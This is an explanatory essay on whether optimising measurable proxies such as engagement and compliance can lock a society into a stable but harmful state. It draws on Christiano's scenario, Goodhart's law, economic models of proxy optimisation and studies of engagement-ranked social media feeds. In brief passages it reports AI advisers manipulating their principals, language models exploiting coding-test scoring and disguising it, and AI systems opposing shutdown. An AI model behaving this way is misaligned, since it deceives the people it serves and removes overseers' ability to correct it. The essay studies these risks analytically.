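# Whether optimising efficiency, engagement and compliance can produce a stable but harmful society, and how that differs from collapse

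## The claim and the terms it uses

Companies, public bodies and the AI systems they run tend to pursue what they can measure. A warehouse counts parcels per hour. A social media company counts engagement, meaning recorded use of its product, such as clicks and watch time. An inspectorate counts compliance, meaning how many rules and targets its own records show as met. A recurring claim in writing about AI and institutions is that a whole society run this way could settle into a bad condition and stay there. Its economy would work and might even grow, but the society would serve people worse than it could, and nobody could fix that by acting alone.

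The claim does not depend on AI. Bureaucracies and markets have long used numbers to guide decisions, and much of the evidence comes from them. AI matters because it makes pursuing a numerical target far more effective.

### Christiano's version

The best-known AI version is Part I of *What failure looks like* (2019), a post by Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who helped invent the method of training models on people's ratings of their answers. Christiano was writing against the stock picture of AI catastrophe, in which one malicious system takes its makers by surprise. Part I has no such moment. (Part II, a separate story about systems that seek influence, does end in sudden breakdown.)

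The argument starts with a vote. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Someone who wants to help Bob decide whether he should vote for Alice has no such method, because no quick signal shows whether the help succeeded. They have to understand what they are doing and why it would turn out well. Trial and error suits goals that people can measure easily over short periods, and machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so it widens the gap between those goals and the rest. Christiano gives five pairs:

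| Easy to measure | Hard to measure |
|---|---|
| Persuading someone | Helping them find out what is true |
| Making someone feel less uncertain | Adding to what they know |
| Reported satisfaction with life | A good life |
| Reported crimes | Crimes prevented |
| Wealth on paper | Effective control over resources |

The crime pair has a real example in CompStat, a system US police departments use to track crime and police activity, which feeds into officers' pay and promotion. *Clarifying "What failure looks like"* (Clarke, 2020) gives figures for one year in New York, when reported crime was down 80% but officers in interviews put the true fall at about 40%. The figures come from a podcast, so they deserve some caution. If they are right, the measure exaggerated a real improvement, which is a milder fault than hiding a decline.

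Persuading and informing are harder to tell apart than reported and actual crime. For crime, a researcher can survey victims and compare their answers with police records. The natural way to find out whether someone was informed or merely persuaded is to ask them, but a person who was persuaded well will say they were informed.

Christiano then applies the same process to four institutions. Companies pursue profit as a stand-in for value to customers, and eventually earn most of it by manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Investors own shares in these increasingly profitable companies and try to use the money to change the world, until their advisers find it easier to manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded. Police forces reduce complaints and increase people's reported sense of security, eventually by hiding their own failures and coercing citizens.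 Legislators optimise for seeming to solve problems, and the surest way to do that is to weaken the public's ability to notice problems.

The investors are an odd case because they are rich, they own the companies, and every figure on their statements is going up. They show that this is not simply a story of the strong exploiting the weak. In an interview with Filan (2021), host of the AI safety podcast AXRP, Christiano similarly compared humanity as a whole to a very wealthy person who gives instructions to subordinates, finds that nothing ever really happens, and cannot work out whom to hold to account.

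Much of this world would look fine. "People really will be getting richer for a while," Christiano writes in *What failure looks like*, and there may never be a point when everyone agrees that things have gone wrong, though many people would vaguely sense it. Intellectual elites would argue in good faith over whether the new arrangements were any worse than rule by shareholders and corrupt officials. A country that slowed these changes would fall behind economically and militarily. People would improve the measures and fix the rules for some time, but he expects these repairs to fail eventually.

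This scenario is an outline, without data or dates, and Christiano has since shifted his emphasis towards a faster one. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), a November 2026 podcast interview, he said that the risk of an AI takeover within twelve months was nearer 10% than 1%. His newer worry still includes the older one. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Christiano and the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told a Toronto audience that current training rewards AI for high scores and does not teach it to help people.

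### Proxy, equilibrium, stability

A proxy is a measurable quantity that someone pursues in place of something valued that is harder to measure. Profit, reported crime and watch time are proxies. Using proxies can be reasonable, because nobody can run a hospital or a police force on intuition alone. But a measure tends to stop tracking what it stood for once people or systems optimise it, an observation known as Goodhart's law.

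An equilibrium is a state in which nobody gains by changing their own behaviour while the others keep theirs. It is stable if things return to it after a small disturbance. Neither term implies that the state is good. Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues (2026) point out in *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* that the same people with the same incentives can usually sustain several different patterns of behaviour, some much better than others. They warn that a society could settle into a bad one that is difficult or impossible to escape.

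A small game with invented payoffs shows how this can happen. Ten people work in an office that promotes by hours logged, a proxy for work done. Each can stay late or go home on time. Anyone who stays late gets 6 points, whatever the others do. Anyone who goes home on time gets one point for each person who does so, themselves included, because leaving on time looks worse when fewer people do it.

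| People going home on time | Points for each of them | Points for each person staying late |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 6 |
| 1 | 1 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 6 |
| 6 | 6 | 6 |
| 10 | 10 | – |

When all ten stay late, each gets 6. One person who starts going home on time drops to 1, so nobody does, and everybody staying late is therefore an equilibrium. All ten would prefer that everybody went home on time, because each would then get 10.

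Everyone staying late is also stable. Suppose a rail strike makes three people leave on time for a month. Each gets 3, sees that staying late would bring 6, and goes back to staying late when the strike ends. The same happens with any group of up to five. If six people leave on time, they lose nothing by continuing, and each person still staying late would go from 6 to 7 by joining them. A "small" disturbance in this office is therefore one that affects at most five people.

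Once all ten go home on time, they keep doing so too, because anyone who stayed late alone would drop from 10 points to 6. This changes if each late worker also gets a point for every colleague who has gone home, as the likelier candidate for promotion. Someone who stays late while the other nine leave now gets 15. Staying late then earns more points whatever the others do, so an agreement to stop will not last unless something enforces it, such as a rule that locks the building at six o'clock. This is a good deal harder than changing the habit under the first payoffs, because the ten must keep enforcing the agreement instead of just switching together once.

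Clarke describes a police chief in much the same position as the lone worker. The chief realises that chasing a lower reported crime rate is producing perverse results, and would like to stop. But stopping would probably raise the reported rate, and the chief's career depends on it.

### What counts as harm

A stable equilibrium is harmful if it leaves people worse off than another state they could reach by agreement, law or some other joint act. In the office example, the comparison is 6 against 10.

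Comparing a society with its past does not settle whether it is harmful. If the office doubled everyone's points, its staff would be better off than last year and still worse off than they could be. A society can also be worse off than it was but unable to return to how it lived before. Clarke cites the argument that farming made human life worse on average for thousands of years, through epidemics, physical strain and a poorer diet, though researchers dispute part of the skeletal evidence. Even if the argument is right, foraging cannot be the standard for judging harm, because farming communities soon grew larger than foraging could feed and their members could not all have gone back to it.

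Inequality is also a separate complaint. The ten late workers are perfectly equal, and the members of a very unequal society may have no joint move that would make them better off.

In real cases, unlike the office example, somebody usually profits from the bad state, such as a shareholder or a chief whose figures look good. If a state counted as harmful only when everyone would gain from changing it, almost none would qualify. A workable definition counts a state as harmful when those who would gain from the change could compensate those who would lose and still be better off.

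Deciding who judges is a deeper difficulty. An arrangement that lasts will shape what people want, so they may come to like it. Christiano raised this with Filan, saying that a society that goes down a bad path ends up, almost by construction, content with where it is, and there is nobody outside it to call for another try. The test needs the judgement people would make if they knew both states well, which is hard to observe. Reported satisfaction can't substitute for that judgement because it is one of the proxies in dispute.

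The test also clarifies how bad Christiano's ending is meant to be. Clarke lists four readings. In the bleakest, humans dwindle to extinction much as insects do now. In another, they live free of disease but spend their lives in addictive, unrewarding virtual worlds. The other two are better than the present, though humans use only part of the resources the universe could have offered them. In one they keep some influence, and in the other they lead fairly worthwhile lives. Clarke thinks Christiano had in mind the version where human values survive as one force among many, and sees no clear reason why it should be the most likely. If harm means decline from today, the two better endings don't count as harmful, but all four can if harm is measured against what people could have achieved together.

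### Getting worse and coming to rest

The claim combines two statements that writers often conflate: that things slowly get worse, and that they then settle into a bad state. Most of Part I is about the first. It describes proxies diverging from the goals they stand for, human reasoning weakening, and people gradually losing control. People lose all real ability to steer society only at the end, and Clarke notes that the post leaves unclear why this loss should become permanent.

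A decline still under way is not an equilibrium, because somebody is still changing what they do because the change pays. In the office, the decline is the fall from five people going home on time to none, and the equilibrium is ten people at their desks every evening. A decline may also never reach an equilibrium, since it can reverse or continue until something breaks. Trivedi and colleagues make the related point that social life need not arrive at any equilibrium, since the equilibrium itself keeps moving.

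Their opening example shows how easily the two are confused. On an imagined Friday in 2027, three competing AI booking systems in San Francisco make phantom reservations to secure tables for their users. Restaurants respond by overbooking, and prices adjust to demand that does not exist. By the end of the evening, fully booked restaurants have empty tables and hundreds of people cannot get dinner, although every system has met its objective. When the story stops, each side is still reacting to the other, and the restaurants might demand deposits by Monday, so the example illustrates collective harm well but doesn't show whether the system would come to rest.

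Behaviour can also hold steady while what it depends on is running down. A fishing fleet may land the same catch every year from a shrinking stock, with no captain able to gain by fishing less. This looks like an equilibrium, but it can last only until the fish run out.

A falling trend can support the first statement, but the second needs evidence that people tried to leave the bad state, or that events pushed them out of it, and that they came back.

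### The links the claim needs

Four things must hold for the full claim to be true.

1. The measure diverges from the value. If profit or watch time kept tracking what people care about, pursuing it harder would do good.
2. People cannot leave alone. The office has this property by design, and real settings may not. Christiano's reason for expecting it with AI, in the interview with Filan, is that someone who stops delegating to AI may have nothing comparably efficient to delegate to.
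3. Correction fails. Voters, courts and regulators exist partly to make the joint moves that individuals cannot. Clarke gives two reasons why they might be slow: influential people profit from the measure and lobby to protect it, and the public is unsure that anything is wrong. Defenders of the system can point to rising figures, while critics may have only a feeling that the world is not as good as it could be.
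4. The result persists. Stability covers small disturbances only, and a war or a new technology is not small. Here Clarke relies on dependency, as when medical schools close because AI does the doctoring and nobody is left who could take the work back, and on AI systems opposing attempts to switch them off.

Clarke attributes late repairs to short-term incentives, lobbying and uncertainty. Only dependency and opposition could turn that delay into lock-in, a state that would last a very long time because the means of changing it are gone or blocked. The AI version therefore depends most on the fourth link, which has the least historical precedent.

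The whole claim is less likely to be true than any one of its links. A reader who gave each link a 70% chance, assuming the earlier ones held, would give the whole claim a 24% chance. Dropping the fourth link raises the figure to 34% and leaves a more modest claim about a bad state that lasts until something large enough dislodges it.

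## Why pursuing a measure harder can damage what it stands for

Goodhart's law dates from the 1970s, when an economist and a psychologist each described the problem, though they meant slightly different things.

Around 1970, Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, found a fairly stable relationship between the amount of money in the British economy, people's incomes and interest rates. The Bank took this as one reason to drop its direct limits on lending and control the money supply through interest rates instead. The relationship broke down within a couple of years. Goodhart attributed this largely to banks competing for deposits once the limits were gone. They paid better interest, which changed how much money people chose to hold. In 1975 he turned the experience into a half-joking law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) gives the original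 wording: "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". The best-known version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", comes from a 1997 article by Marilyn Strathern on audits in British universities, according to *Goodhart's Law* in FORRT's glossary of research terms.

The psychologist Donald Campbell studied how to evaluate social programmes. His law is that the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more "subject it will be to corruption pressures" and the more likely it is to "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor". One of his examples was a scheme in Texarkana that paid contractors according to how much pupils' test scores rose. The contractors taught the pupils the answers to questions on the final test.

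Goodhart's statement is about a measure becoming unreliable. Campbell's also covers damage to what is being measured, as when children in Texarkana spent lessons on answers that were no use to them after the test. A society could live with unreliable measures for a long time, so the claim about a harmful equilibrium depends mostly on the damage Campbell described.

### Four ways a measure fails

Manheim and Garrabrant sort the failures into four kinds by their cause.

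*Regressional* failure is the mildest. A measure consists of the thing wanted plus some error, so anyone who picks the highest scores also selects for errors that inflate them. *Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) points out that height goes with skill at basketball, but the best few players are unlikely to be the tallest, even among very tall people. A coach who picks on height alone still gets a better team than one who picks at random, but not as good a team as the heights suggest. Every imperfect measure has this problem, but people can allow for it. If luck counts for as much as ability in a trial match, and both follow a bell curve, a player who beats the average by ten points is typically five points better, so the coach can halve the lead. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on the theory of agents that are part of the world they act on, accordingly treats this as the easiest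 kind to beat.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) works through the same model of a goal plus an error. The effect stays very weak when errors follow a bell curve, but when extreme errors are more common than extreme true values, a higher score at the top of the range can mean a lower true value. Suppose a registry gets one birth year in 10,000 wrong by several decades. Most people recorded as 105 would be about that old. Nearly everyone recorded as 118 would be there because of a typing error, and their average true age would be well below that of the people recorded as 105.

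*Extremal* failure happens when people push a measure beyond the range in which anyone has checked it. Someone who walks 8,000 steps a day is usually healthier than someone who walks 2,000, but someone who walks 60,000 every day to raise the count will probably get injured. This kind is harder to anticipate because the link between the measure and what it stands for changes sharply past some point, and all the data come from before that point.

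In *causal* failure, the measure and the goal are correlated for a reason that no longer holds when someone changes the measure directly. Pupils who sit at the front of a class may get better marks because keen pupils choose to sit there. Moving the other pupils forward would do little for their marks. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes how this could happen in AI training, which often uses a model that predicts people's ratings instead of asking people. If informative answers tend to be both long and good, the rating model may learn to favour length. Training an AI to score well on that model then produces longer answers that are no better.

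*Adversarial* failure needs a second party with aims of its own. Manheim imagines a teacher who notices that pupils who ask questions learn more, and so gives marks for asking them. Pupils start asking questions for the marks, and everybody learns less. The 2022 work on rating models left this kind of failure out because the AI models it studied were too weak to manipulate their measure on purpose. Language models can now do this, and the philosopher Sven Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, cites later work in which they exploit flaws in the scoring of coding tasks and disguise what they have done.

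A society whose measures suffered only from regressional failure, with bell-curve errors, would get less than it expected but would still be better off for using them. Real damage must have other causes. Much of it occurs because an hour spent on one thing can't be spent on another, which is a simpler cause than any of the four kinds of failure.

### Ten hours of a teacher's time

Suppose a teacher has ten hours to divide between two kinds of work. The school can measure the results of one kind, such as drilling pupils for standard tests. It has no good measure for the other, such as encouraging curiosity and teaching pupils to write well. Let m be the hours of measured work and h the hours of unmeasured work.

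The economists Holmstrom and Milgrom modelled jobs of this sort in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). In the central version, the worker minds how much total effort the job takes, but not how it is divided between tasks. On a fixed salary, the teacher therefore has no reason to refuse the even split the school asks for. If the school adds even a small bonus for test results, each hour moved from h to m brings more pay for the same effort, so the teacher spends all ten hours on m. The best contract can therefore be a fixed wage, even though test results are easy to measure and the teacher responds strongly to pay.

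More generally, the case for rewarding one task gets weaker as the other tasks competing for the same person's attention become harder to measure. A school with a perfect arithmetic test could still be wise not to pay teachers by its results if the other things they teach are hard to measure.

The full model also includes risk. The employer chooses bonus rates α to maximise

B(t) − C(t) − ½ r αᵀΣα,

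where t is the worker's effort on each task, B is the benefit to the employer, C is the cost of effort to the worker, r is the worker's dislike of risk, and Σ describes the noise in the measures. The worker then chooses t to suit themselves, given α. The last term is there because a noisy measure makes pay partly a lottery, and a cautious worker wants compensation for that. For the same reason, Holmstrom said in a lecture summarised by MIT Sloan that high-risk industries do better with fixed salaries, while steadier and more transparent jobs can take more performance measures.

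The fixed-wage result depends largely on two assumptions. The worker must be willing to put in a fair amount of effort without a bonus, and the unmeasured work must matter a great deal to the employer. If teachers on a fixed salary did no work, a bonus would be an improvement even if it led to a lot of test drill.

The model fits some common employment practices. Electronics firms tend to use their own sales staff, rather than independent agents, when part of a salesperson's performance is hard to measure. A magazine may pay a freelance writer by the word and a staff reporter a salary. These patterns are only modest evidence for the model, because other theories can explain them too. But they suggest that many employers already know the danger and avoid tying pay too closely to what they can measure.

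### What an optimiser does to the things left out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) replace the worker with a machine. A person cares about several attributes of the world and wants more of each, but resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one means less of another. The machine's proxy includes only some of them, and the machine keeps increasing that proxy as far as possible.

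If the world settles down under such a machine, every attribute missing from the proxy ends up at its lowest possible level. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the machine could lower it slightly, use the freed resources on something in the proxy, and get a higher score, so the world would not yet have settled.

Their example is a recommender system, the software that chooses what people see on a social media site. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Total value is the sum of the amounts of these four things. The squares of the four amounts can't add up to more than 100, a cap that represents the limits of users' attention and screen space. Total value is highest, at 20, when each amount is 5.

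The designers put revenue and quality in the proxy and leave out diversity and well-being, which are harder to measure. Suppose the system starts with 2 each of revenue and quality and about 6.8 each of the other two, for a total of 17.6, and that nothing can fall below zero. As the system shifts resources towards revenue and quality, the total rises to 20, then falls to 14.1 by the time diversity and well-being reach zero. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found an eventual net loss whichever two attributes they put in the proxy. The numbers are invented, and only studies of real users can show whether real feeds follow this curve.

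An attribute at its minimum is not always a disaster, because the minimum may be tolerable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give two conditions under which the person eventually falls below any level of value one cares to name:

1. Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
2. At least one omitted attribute can fall so low that gains elsewhere cannot make up for it.

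The first condition follows naturally from diminishing returns. Under some technical assumptions, it holds if the value gained by spending a little more on an attribute shrinks towards zero as the attribute grows. If both conditions hold, and the proxy is fixed and leaves something out, neither a different optimisation method nor a better choice of attributes prevents the loss.

The machine in this model settles in a bad state, as the wider claim requires. But it is a single machine that nobody interferes with. The model has no rival firms, voters or users who can leave, so it cannot show that a society would stay in such a state.

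### How far the value falls

The size of the loss depends on how total value changes when some work is neglected, as the example of the teacher's ten hours shows. Suppose first that total value is √m + √h, so each extra hour of either kind of work adds less than the one before. Five hours of each give 2.24 from each part and 4.47 in total. Moving all ten hours to measured work raises the measured part, which the school watches, by 41%, from 2.24 to 3.16, but cuts the total by 29%, from 4.47 to 3.16.

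Now suppose total value is ln m + ln h, where ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithm of a number falls without limit as the number approaches zero, so there is no limit to how much value can be lost.

| Measured hours m | Unmeasured hours h | √m + √h | ln m + ln h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 4.47 | 3.22 |
| 6 | 4 | 4.45 | 3.18 |
| 9 | 1 | 4.00 | 2.20 |
| 9.9 | 0.1 | 3.46 | −0.01 |
| 9.999 | 0.001 | 3.19 | −4.61 |
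| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | no lower limit |

The two formulas give nearly the same results in the top rows but very different results in the bottom ones. The square root suits things whose neglect is a pity, such as a school's drama club. The logarithm suits things whose absence makes everything else worthless, such as working brakes on a school bus. If value were m + h, the split between m and h would not matter.

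Neth's criticism of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell concerns these floors. Their second condition may well fail, and then the minimum limits the damage. Their first condition is too strict, because it excludes every case where there is a limit to how bad things can get. A proxy can still do harm in such cases, as in the square-root school, which has a floor but loses 29%.

Neth offers two conditions instead. *Minimal Balance* holds if the best achievable state requires more than the minimum of something the proxy omits. Maximising the proxy then cannot lead to the best state. *Actual Balance* holds if something the proxy omits is above its minimum today, and every achievable state with that thing at its minimum would be worse than today. Maximising the proxy is then worse than doing nothing.

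A workplace with idle time can meet the weaker condition and fail the stronger one. Suppose the teacher starts with two hours of each kind of work and wastes the other six. Under the square-root formula, value is 2.83. If a bonus for test results first fills the idle time, the teacher does eight hours of measured work and two of unmeasured work, and value rises to 4.24. If more pressure then shifts the last two unmeasured hours to measured work, value drops to 3.16. The school has overshot badly but is still better off than when it started. Neth has a similar example in which happiness and beauty compete for resources. If the world starts with 3 of each, maximising happiness alone lowers total value from 6 to about 4.25. If it starts with 2 of each, doing so raises total value from 4 to about 4.25.

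Pursuing a proxy to the limit can still improve a place that starts out badly run, and it does no harm if the best outcome would also neglect what the proxy leaves out. Neth's results also concern the end of the process, without estimating when that would come, and an optimiser with only partial control over the world may never reach it.

Actual Balance probably holds for most working societies. They have some honesty in public life and some time for family, for example, and losing either entirely would be worse than the present, whatever happened to output. But few organisations have ever pushed anything to its minimum, because their staff get tired, have scruples or miss opportunities. Neth expects AI to weaken this protection, since developers train AI systems under heavy optimisation pressure and can deploy one system worldwide.

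### Keeping a proxy useful

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell study two remedies. One is to stop the machine from changing anything the proxy omits, so that every gain in the proxy is a real gain. In the slack school, this would protect the two hours of unmeasured work and let the bonus fill only the idle time, so the process would stop at 4.24. This remedy is difficult to apply because the list of things to protect is long and nobody knows everything that belongs on it.

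The other remedy is for people to revise the proxy at regular intervals, or to switch the machine off. This isn't guaranteed to work by itself, because a machine might do enormous damage to an omitted attribute for a tiny gain before the first review. It works if the machine also wastes no resources and changes the world slowly compared with the time people need to react. People can then put whatever matters most at the moment into the proxy, and replace it when priorities change. For instance, when the teacher spends nine hours on measured work and one on unmeasured work, an extra minute of unmeasured work is worth three times as much as an extra minute of measured work under the square-root formula, so the school should change its target. In theory, combining both remedies leads to the best state.

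Neth objects that people could do this only if they could measure every attribute and how much each one matters, in which case they would hardly need a proxy. A less demanding approach is to pursue the best proxy available and stop when life in general gets worse. This requires only that people can tell whether life is getting better or worse. But the harm may arrive late, unrelated events may hide it, and an AI system might resist being switched off. The approach also fails if the thing being optimised is people's sense of how life is going, as Christiano expects it to be for police forces and legislators.

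These problems are a reason to put less pressure on proxies, not to abandon them. In the square-root example, the first hour the teacher moves away from an even split lowers the total by 0.02, and the last lowers it by 0.84. Gentle pressure on a decent proxy therefore does almost no harm even when the hours were already divided perfectly, and it does a lot of good when people were wasting time. Manheim credits metrics with improvements in business, medicine, public safety and education, and attributes their well-publicised failures partly to that success, which encouraged people to use metrics ever more widely.

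Having no measure does harm too. A head teacher without test results still has to decide whom to promote, and may do it by impression or favour. No one may notice for years that a class cannot read. According to Neth, measuring the real thing is worth the money if it costs less than the loss from using a proxy, which is the gap between the best achievable value and the value that maximising the proxy produces. For the teacher's ten hours, that gap is 1.31 under the square-root formula. It is infinite under the logarithmic formula, so any finite price is worth paying.

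Better design can also narrow the gap between a measure and what it stands for. Holmstrom and Milgrom recommend dividing jobs by how easy the work is to measure. One teacher could drill basic skills and earn a bonus, while another taught writing and reasoning on a fixed salary, so the bonus would not pull time away from unmeasured work. Manheim suggests that before introducing a measure, managers imagine how people might game it, and that they combine several measures, keep some secret, or choose which to use at random or after the work is done. However, staff tend to distrust a measure they cannot see, and they cannot learn much from it.

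All of these repairs depend on somebody in charge wanting the unmeasured work done. A school wants curious pupils, even though it cannot measure curiosity. But a company that earns money from watch time may lose nothing when its users get less out of watching, so it may have little reason to look for a better measure.

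## What engagement optimisation does to people

Social media companies want people to come back for years and look at advertisements, but they can't tell whether showing one particular post helped with that. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* treats engagement primarily as a proxy for the company's own long-term goals, such as revenue, and it may be quite a good one. Most of the experiments instead examine whether engagement also tracks what users want or what is good for them.

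### How a feed ranks posts

The major platforms build their feeds in much the same way:

1. The software cuts the available posts down to a few hundred candidates with a quick, rough filter, because scoring every post would take too long.
2. For each candidate, it estimates how likely this user is to like, share or reply to it, or how long they will watch. The estimate comes from how similar users reacted to similar posts. Past behaviour is the main evidence, and there is plenty of it. Someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves records on more than half a million videos.
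3. It multiplies each estimate by a weight and adds up the results.
4. It sorts the candidates by score and makes some adjustments, such as spreading out posts from the same account.

A post's score is therefore w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + …, where each p is the probability of one kind of action and each w is the value the company puts on that action.

The weight a ranking algorithm gives each kind of engagement strongly affects what people see. Twitter (now X) published part of its ranking code in 2023. According to CSMaP's *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm?*, a like was worth half a retweet, a reply 27 retweets, and a reply that the original poster answered 75. Suppose a user has a 10% chance of liking a friend's holiday photo and a 1% chance of retweeting it, but a 1% chance of liking a politician's insult and a 2% chance of replying to it. Counted in retweets, the photo scores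 0.10 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 1 = 0.06, and the insult scores 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.02 × 27 = 0.545. The insult ranks above the photo with about nine times the score, although the user is ten times more likely to like the photo.

The formula does count some signs of dislike. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* notes that a predicted click on "not interested" weighed heavily against a tweet, so users could improve their feeds by spending a little time clicking it. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* lists 15 actions that X's newer model predicts, including blocking, muting and reporting an account, which all lower the score. But users have to act to send these signals. A person who reads an insult, feels worse and scrolls on may leave only a record of the time they spent looking at it.

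Companies do replace measures that work badly. YouTube ranked videos by clicks until 2012, when it switched to expected watch time because misleading thumbnails had become so common. TikTok gives a lot of weight to whether people finish a video, which may be why clips under 15 seconds still dominate there long after the company dropped its limit on length.

Feed algorithms are poor at predicting what an individual will engage with. On most platforms people engage with fewer than 1% of the posts they are shown, and on TikTok with slightly over 5%. The algorithms predict the behaviour of large groups better, but they can still count a minority's reaction as success. The Knight First Amendment Institute gives the example of advertisements showing toenail fungus. If one person in a thousand clicks out of morbid curiosity, the advertising system counts that as a good result, but it doesn't record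 how many others left the page in disgust.

### Reactions and wishes

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) tested whether Twitter's ranking gave people what they wanted. The researchers recruited 806 users in February 2023, and a browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen for each of them. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts each person followed, which is what a chronological feed would have shown. Participants then rated all the tweets, mixed together in random order.

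The table gives the algorithm's effect in standard deviations, a measure of how much ratings ordinarily vary. If the ratings followed a bell curve, an effect of 0.47 would mean that the average tweet the algorithm chose was angrier than about 68% of those in the chronological feed.

| What participants rated | Effect of the algorithm |
|---|---|
| Anger in the tweets | +0.47 |
| Anger in the political tweets | +0.75 |
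| Hostility to the reader's political opponents | +0.24 |
| The reader's own anger | +0.27 |
| The reader's own happiness | +0.12 |
| The reader's view of political opponents | −0.17 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Wanting to see such tweets, politics only | −0.18 |

In the last two rows, users slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, which doesn't support the simplest complaint about feeds, that they show people things nobody wants. But the preference is tiny, given that the algorithm can pick from a vast number of tweets using years of data on each user, while the alternative just shows the latest posts. On politics, the algorithm did worse than showing the latest posts, although Twitter's own tests had found that it made people spend more time on the site.

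Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed that ranked the same twenty or so tweets by whether users said they wanted to see more like them. This feed was less angry and less partisan, but nearly all of the improvement came from removing tweets by the reader's opponents and attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common. Ranking by what people say they want would therefore make a feed more pleasant, but might leave readers with a worse idea of what their opponents think. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell sharply without this side effect.

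The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole, and people do not normally stop to rate every tweet. The comparison may also understate the effect of ranking, because the algorithm recommended some of the accounts people follow.

Part of the gap between how people react to posts and what they want to see arises because the software scores one post at a time, while people also care about the mix. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), young adults distinguished between posts that would draw engagement and posts that an ideal feed would put first. They weighed balance and diversity, among other things, across the whole feed, and a single click can't express a wish for balance.

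Replies account for another part. Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* describes a study published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2026, in which researchers surveyed 715 American users of X about 19 basic values, such as humility and hedonism. They then compared the values expressed in each person's algorithmic feed with those in their feed of accounts they followed. The algorithm was more likely to promote posts that clashed with a user's values than posts that matched them.

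The university's summary attributes this to people engaging more with what they disagree with. The researchers' own article in Stuff is more precise. People mostly followed accounts and liked posts that shared their values, but they tended to reply to posts they objected to. Replies made up just 6.8% of interactions, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), but X's ranking gave them far more weight than likes, which is also why the holiday photo ranked below the insult.

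The mismatch was more than four times as large for Democrats as for Republicans. The researchers think this is because Democrats object more to the posts they reply to. A simpler explanation may be that the algorithm tended to promote posts about tradition, rules and security to everybody. Ziv Epstein, the first author, told 404 Media that X may just have more right-wing content. The research was observational, so it cannot separate these causes. In an earlier project, *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), users picked the values they wanted their feed to reflect, and the resulting order did not correlate with X's own. A ranking unrelated to people's values is a milder fault than one that works against them, and which fault occurs probably varies with the platform, the user and the month.

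The effect also varies with the weights in the ranking algorithm. After the 2026 findings came out, X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, said the company knew that people who replied angrily to posts were being shown more posts like them. It had recently given predicted replies 15 times the weight when the post came from a friend, which Bier said cut rage-bait by an order of magnitude. If Bier's own figure is roughly right, X removed much of the problem by changing a single weight, without waiting for its rivals to act.

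### From the feed to the person

A worse feed does not necessarily make its users worse. To test whether it does, William Brady of Northwestern University and colleagues used Bluesky, which lets outsiders build their own feeds. They randomly assigned 2,000 American users to one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election. One ranked posts by engagement, like the feeds on X or Facebook, and one was chronological. The third, which the team called "diversified extremity", gave less weight to the most prolific and extreme accounts and favoured posts likely to lead to constructive discussion.

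According to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*, the engagement feed's largest increases over the chronological feed were in moral outrage and political content, at roughly 37% before the election and nearly 80% after it. The engagement feed also led users to think their network was more hostile to the other party than it was.

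Surprisingly, they also thought their network was less tolerant of toxic language than it was, according to Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* (2026). Brady guesses that toxic posts often attract many objections, which makes disapproval look widespread.

People on the engagement feed did not post, like or share differently from the others, and hardly anyone in the experiment engaged with toxic content at all. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* found a different result in earlier laboratory work, which used a simulated platform and 7,295 participants. Engagement ranking made people overestimate how normal it was to post moralising and emotional political content, which made them more inclined to post it themselves. An intention stated in a laboratory is weaker evidence than two months of real behaviour, although Bluesky's users lean left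 and may not be typical.

Attitudes are harder to change than perceptions. During the 2020 US election, academics working with Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, ran several large experiments, published from 2023 onwards. They replaced the ranked feed with a chronological one for some users. For others, they removed reshared posts, showed fewer posts from like-minded sources, or removed political advertisements. Users with the chronological feed saw substantially different political content and used the platforms less, but their political attitudes, including their dislike of the other party, showed no detectable change. The other experiments also found little or no effect on attitudes.

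*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) gives a reason to think that feeds influence politics. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid 4,965 active users of X to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. Some participants had previously used the chronological feed, so the researchers could test switching the algorithm on as well as off. The table shows the change each switch made, in percentage points, compared with similar users who stayed on their original feed.

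| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing Republican policy priorities | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Calling investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Negative view of Ukraine's president, Zelensky | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Following conservative accounts | +3.7 | +0.2 |

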